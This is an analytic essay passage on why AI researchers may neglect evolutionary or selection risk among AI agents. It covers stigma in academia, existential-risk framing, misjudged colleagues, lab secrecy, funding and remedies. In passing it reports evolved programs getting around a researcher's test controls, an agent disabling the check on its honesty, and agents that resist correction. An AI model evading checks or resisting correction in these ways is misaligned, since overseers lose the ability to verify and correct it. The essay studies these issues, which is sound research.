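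Some safety researchers have little interest in publishing at machine-learning conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts that David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked those outside universities why they didn't. They typically answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Another reason is that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. However, machine-learning researchers of every kind now post papers online before review, so a safety paper can still reach some of them without a conference.

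The rival explanation is that researchers ignore the argument because they have no use for it. Someone who improves medical image recognition does not need a theory of selection among agents, even if they work near biologists. Researchers may also ignore work relevant to goals they support. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) reports that AI researchers would like AI systems to respect human values, yet ignore work in the social sciences. If they treat evolutionary biology the same way, more joint conferences would help only those who already see a reason to attend. The distance between departments also cannot explain why engineers who use selection to breed programs might not think of it as a hazard.

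### The professional cost of speaking up

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about self-improving AI, and several said that universities discourage the subject. A PhD student said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion in academic circles risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said scepticism is part of academic culture, where people who do not criticise seem not to know enough. Field and colleagues trace this attitude to decades of unfulfilled promises about AI and to peer review, which rewards critical analysis.

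The claim that academics fear losing funding is weaker. It comes from a researcher at a frontier lab, not a university, who said academics feel they cannot talk about such things or they will "lose funding or something". Field and colleagues give no example of a lost grant. Such a fear can silence people even if it is mistaken, but accounts from academics themselves would be better evidence that they have it.

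Transformer found similar attitudes towards research on alignment. Krueger said most academics wrote it off as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared suspicion of the field to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger is one of the interviews' three authors, so his account does not independently confirm them.

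The stigma may already be fading. Saphra also called safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, grew about twentyfold in three years. Students who now avoid the subject may be following an older generation's sense of what is respectable. All these accounts concern alignment or intelligence explosions, and the stigma around evolutionary risk could be weaker or stronger. The idea has the backing of established biologists and a leading journal, but it also invites comparison with science fiction about machines that reproduce.

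Researchers at frontier labs describe the opposite atmosphere. All those Field and colleagues interviewed had engaged with self-improvement scenarios and reported regular discussions at work. One said the company's leaders raise these worries themselves and encourage staff to think about them. Another said even colleagues who do not believe in AGI join these discussions. A former lab researcher thought working at a lab makes rapid progress hard to deny, because staff remember objections from two and four years earlier and have seen them proved wrong.

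Sceptics reply that labs attract people who already believe. Interviewees at the labs acknowledged that "deep believers" often leave universities to join them. Even a modest preference would have a large effect. Suppose that one academic in five is a believer, and that believers are five times as likely as others to move to a lab. Among those who move, the odds of being a believer are

(1/4) × 5 = 5/4

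so about 56% of the lab's recruits would be believers, compared with 20% of academics, although nobody had changed their mind. Sceptical interviewees added that labs answer to investors, who reward bold claims, while academics answer to reviewers, who punish them.

First-hand experience, recruitment and commercial incentives could all help explain lab researchers' views, and interviewing people only once cannot separate these factors. Surveying researchers shortly before they join a lab and again two years later would help. If their views changed much more than those of similar people who stayed at universities, recruitment could not be the whole explanation.

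Some academics may also stay silent because they disagree with the concern. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 47% of those asked thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and a professor who thinks so has no reason to bring it up. Attitudes may also vary by country. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people on the social network Weibo regard an intelligence explosion as impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies mainly want to make money from applications. Interviewees described similar doubts in Germany and the United Kingdom, but there were so few interviewees that these are only impressions.

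### The framing of existential risk

The way advocates present an argument can put off researchers who hear it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that tying AI safety to existential risk "may exclude" researchers who care about safety for other reasons. They add that it could mislead the public about what the field does and lead people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures.

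A review of 383 papers on AI safety, nearly all peer-reviewed, found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system fail. The smallest dealt with what the reviewers call undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that modify their own code and agents that resist correction. This range of topics supports the reviewers' claim that safety research covers much more than extinction. They acknowledge that they may have missed important work, because they left out most preprints and did not cover online forums.

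The review does not show that the existential framing drives anyone away, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified papers and did not ask researchers about the framing. The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from one prominent researcher, Thomas Dietterich, who refused to complete the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American reports that he objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist. In the UCL survey, more researchers named hype as their greatest worry (5.1%) than existential risk (3.4%), so some researchers do dislike dramatic claims.

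Framing the concern as an existential risk might also attract people, because researchers who would never read a paper on software reliability may read one about human survival. According to Responsible AI UK, the language of existential risk has grown from "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into a more mainstream way to think about AI.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry addressed their claim of neglect to debates on existential risk, but evolutionary risk could easily be presented in other ways. An engineer can take an interest in how Avida's programs learned to recognise Ofria's test without thinking about extinction, and the same problem could arise at any company that copies its best-scoring agents. However, a researcher who first meets selection as a testing problem may never consider what would happen if people lost control of the copying. Leaving out the worst outcome would also mislead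 readers if that outcome is a serious possibility.

It is also possible that researchers object to the argument itself. Those who rejected the shutdown argument in Gates's interviews mostly trusted designers or monitoring to prevent the problem, and presenting the argument differently would not change that. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving researchers the same account of selection under different headings, one about human extinction and one about unreliable software, and asking which steps they accept.

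### Misjudged colleagues

Researchers may keep quiet because they wrongly think their colleagues disagree with them. Psychologists call this mistake pluralistic ignorance. Suppose four people in a department of ten privately worry about evolving AI, but each would speak up only after hearing two others do so. Nobody speaks, so each of the four concludes that no one else is worried. If two visitors raised the concern at a seminar, all four would join in, and opinion in the department would seem to have changed suddenly.

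Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, have misjudged one another in this way. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Julian Michael and colleagues asked them for their opinions and for predictions of how others would answer. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents had expected about 47%. They also underestimated how much their colleagues valued interdisciplinary work.

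That last result suggests that someone who hesitates to bring biology into an AI department may be overestimating the resistance. But the survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, covered one branch of AI, and found its most striking errors in beliefs about research methods. Although it shows that AI researchers can be badly wrong about one another, it doesn't establish whether they are wrong about who fears evolving AI.

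The PhD student who expected derision may have made a similar mistake about intelligence explosions. In 2023, 53% of the researchers whom AI Impacts asked gave the argument for an explosion at least about an even chance of being right, which suggests that the profession does not consider the idea mad. But someone who gives an idea even odds in an anonymous survey may judge it much more harshly when reviewing a grant application, and a single hostile reviewer can block a proposal.

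The same caution applies to remarks about other people's ignorance. One of the 25 interviewees doubted that most AI researchers even think about self-improvement, and a lab researcher found it "ironic" that academics seemed less well informed than many politicians. Both were guessing about colleagues, which the NLP researchers did badly.

Pluralistic ignorance requires many people to privately share the concern. If hardly any AI researchers worry about selection, those who do are right to think they are alone, and encouraging everyone to speak would reveal little. A survey could settle this by asking researchers whether they accept the evolutionary argument and what share of their colleagues they think accept it.

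### Money and company secrecy

Companies can hold back a concern by controlling what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, not scientific merit. He also said this affects which projects people start, because nobody wants to spend months on work the company may not let them publish. If so, counting rejected papers would miss most of the effect.

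The same article quotes a former OpenAI researcher as saying that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. These accounts come from former employees, who may have grievances. The man who described the review process asked Transformer not to name him because he feared professional retaliation, so people who still hope to work in the industry may be saying less than they know.

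Company leaders do often warn of catastrophe, though. Transformer argues that the warnings help them present themselves as the responsible people who should build the technology first. Staff also speak out, as Evan Hubinger did about human extinction while working at Anthropic.

A company may, however, welcome general warnings while restricting unflattering results, and evidence of evolutionary risk would be unflattering. An outsider would want to know which prompts, memories and agents a company copies into its next products, and whether the ones that are hard to remove tend to survive. Only the company has those records, and it can warn about superintelligence in a speech without releasing them.

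Outsiders may soon see less of the models that can do AI research. In the body of Field and colleagues' paper, 20 interviewees gave a clear answer about what labs would do with such models. Ten expected labs to keep them for internal use, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. The abstract puts the number who expected increasing internal use at 17 of 25, which is more than the ten and the six combined, so one of the counts may use a looser definition. The interviewees' main reasons were commercial. In 12 transcripts they mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors, and in 10 the shortage of computing power, which a company might prefer to use for its own research.

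Such secrecy would hide danger from outside researchers even if companies did not intend it to. If a company ran thousands of agents that improved one another's code, academics could not study selection among them, and might reasonably conclude from public products that no such selection was happening. Other interviewees expected the need for revenue to force companies to release their models, and a few doubted that labs could keep such secrets for long.

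Funding could steer researchers away from the subject even if nobody censors them. In the UCL survey, a majority agreed that the technology industry has too much influence over AI research priorities. Companies have a stronger interest in making their products more capable than in studying how those products might spread against their owners' wishes. According to Transformer, government money does little to make up for this because American federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research.

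Philanthropic money has the opposite effect. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. The funder has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. Transformer discloses in its article that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder. The essay *Epistemics Part 1* argues that such spending, rather than scholars' own judgement, pushes existential risk and AI safety to the top of research agendas, and that it gives these topics prestige through university institutes and conference symposia.

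Anyone who blames industry money for the neglect of extreme risks therefore has to explain why this money has not made up for it. Perhaps it has made up for the neglect of extreme risks in general, but little of it has gone to the study of selection. Testing that would mean reading the grants one by one. A more ordinary explanation is that researchers choose problems they can make progress on, and nobody has yet devised a good way to study selection among deployed agents from outside a company.

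### Does working closer to AI change people's views?

In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, and to name hype as their greatest worry (7% compared with 4%). In interviews at frontier labs, however, researchers told Field and colleagues that they regularly discuss scenarios most of the public has never heard of.

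The two findings mostly concern different people. "Firms" in the UCL survey included any company whose staff had posted an AI paper, from banks to start-ups, and frontier labs employ only a small part of that group. The interviews also took place more than a year later, with people chosen for their interest in self-improvement. When Responsible AI UK compared the sectors on existential risk itself, about 3% in both industry and academia named it as their greatest worry, though frontier labs may well differ from industry as a whole.

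A lab researcher could also give both answers, because they may think the public worries too much about chatbots and too little about automated research. In the UCL survey, similar shares in every sector agreed that most people do not understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

That confidence in computer scientists could be a barrier. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation says that AI researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public, attributing disagreement to a lack of knowledge. A researcher who extends this attitude to biologists may dismiss a warning about evolution because it comes from people who do not train models. No survey has covered this, and it would be a poor reason to dismiss the PNAS article, since Steels is an AI researcher.

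O'Donovan and colleagues relate their results to the "certainty trough", the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea that uncertainty about a technology is lowest among people one step away from building it, such as managers and customers who rely on the builders' word. The builders are less sure because they know the technology's weaknesses, and outsiders who distrust it are also less sure.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain, but their paper doesn't measure this. They asked respondents how much of their job involved AI, which could serve as a rough measure of closeness, but didn't report whether those most involved were less certain. They do show that researchers hold a wide range of opinions, but each researcher could still be certain of her own.

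The 25 interviews, if anything, count against MacKenzie's prediction. Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles and former lab staff were divided. If the people at the labs are closest to the technology, they should have been least sure. But seven people are too few for a fair test, and a researcher who expects obstacles may be just as certain as one who expects none. The labs' preference for believers could also hide the pattern. A proper test would be to ask researchers for a range of plausible dates or probabilities and check whether the ranges are wider among those who train the models themselves.

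The researchers closest to evolutionary risk are those who breed programs and agents. Ofria's programs twice evolved ways around his controls before he found one that worked, and Zhang and colleagues caught an agent disabling the check on its honesty. Both published what went wrong, as we would expect from the certainty trough. Researchers who only use the resulting tools see the successes and may be more confident that people are in control.

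### Remedies that people have tried

Organisations that bring separate communities together are the most visible remedy. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI exists partly to do this, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite it as a sign that co-operation has begun. They found that 59 of the papers they scored, fewer than 2%, seriously tried to connect safety with ethics. Repeating the count in a few years would show whether the share is growing, though not whether the association was responsible.

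Such links currently depend on few people. Roytburg and Miller calculated that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, about 9% of the total, the share of ties between the two groups fell from 16.9% to 9.3%. Removing the first 100 lowered it only to 14.2%, so the network is less fragile than their abstract suggests. They recommend shared research programmes and conferences, but removing authors from the network cannot show how much these would add.

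Mainstream conferences have also begun to cover the subject. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest, scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026. This should make the subject less professionally risky to discuss, since it is hard to call a colleague a crackpot for attending an official session. The growth in applications to MATS shows that more people want to enter safety research. But workshops and training programmes mainly reach people who are already interested, and neither the workshop nor the growth in applications shows how many people learned about selection.

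Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured more transparency to counter secrecy, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. These reports would help outsiders study evolutionary risk only if they covered which agents descend from which, as Rana and Singh propose.

Talking to researchers individually is the remedy with the most direct evidence. Of the 82 people who answered Gates's follow-up email, 12 said the interview had led them to take new action at work. The 97 interviews took roughly 80 hours, or nearly seven hours for each person who reported acting, which is little time compared with most ways of changing what scientists work on. But Gates had no comparison group, some of the 12 might have acted anyway, and the conversations were about alignment and shutdown rather than evolutionary risks. Field did use a comparison group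 when he tested short readings, and he found no clear change in a small sample.
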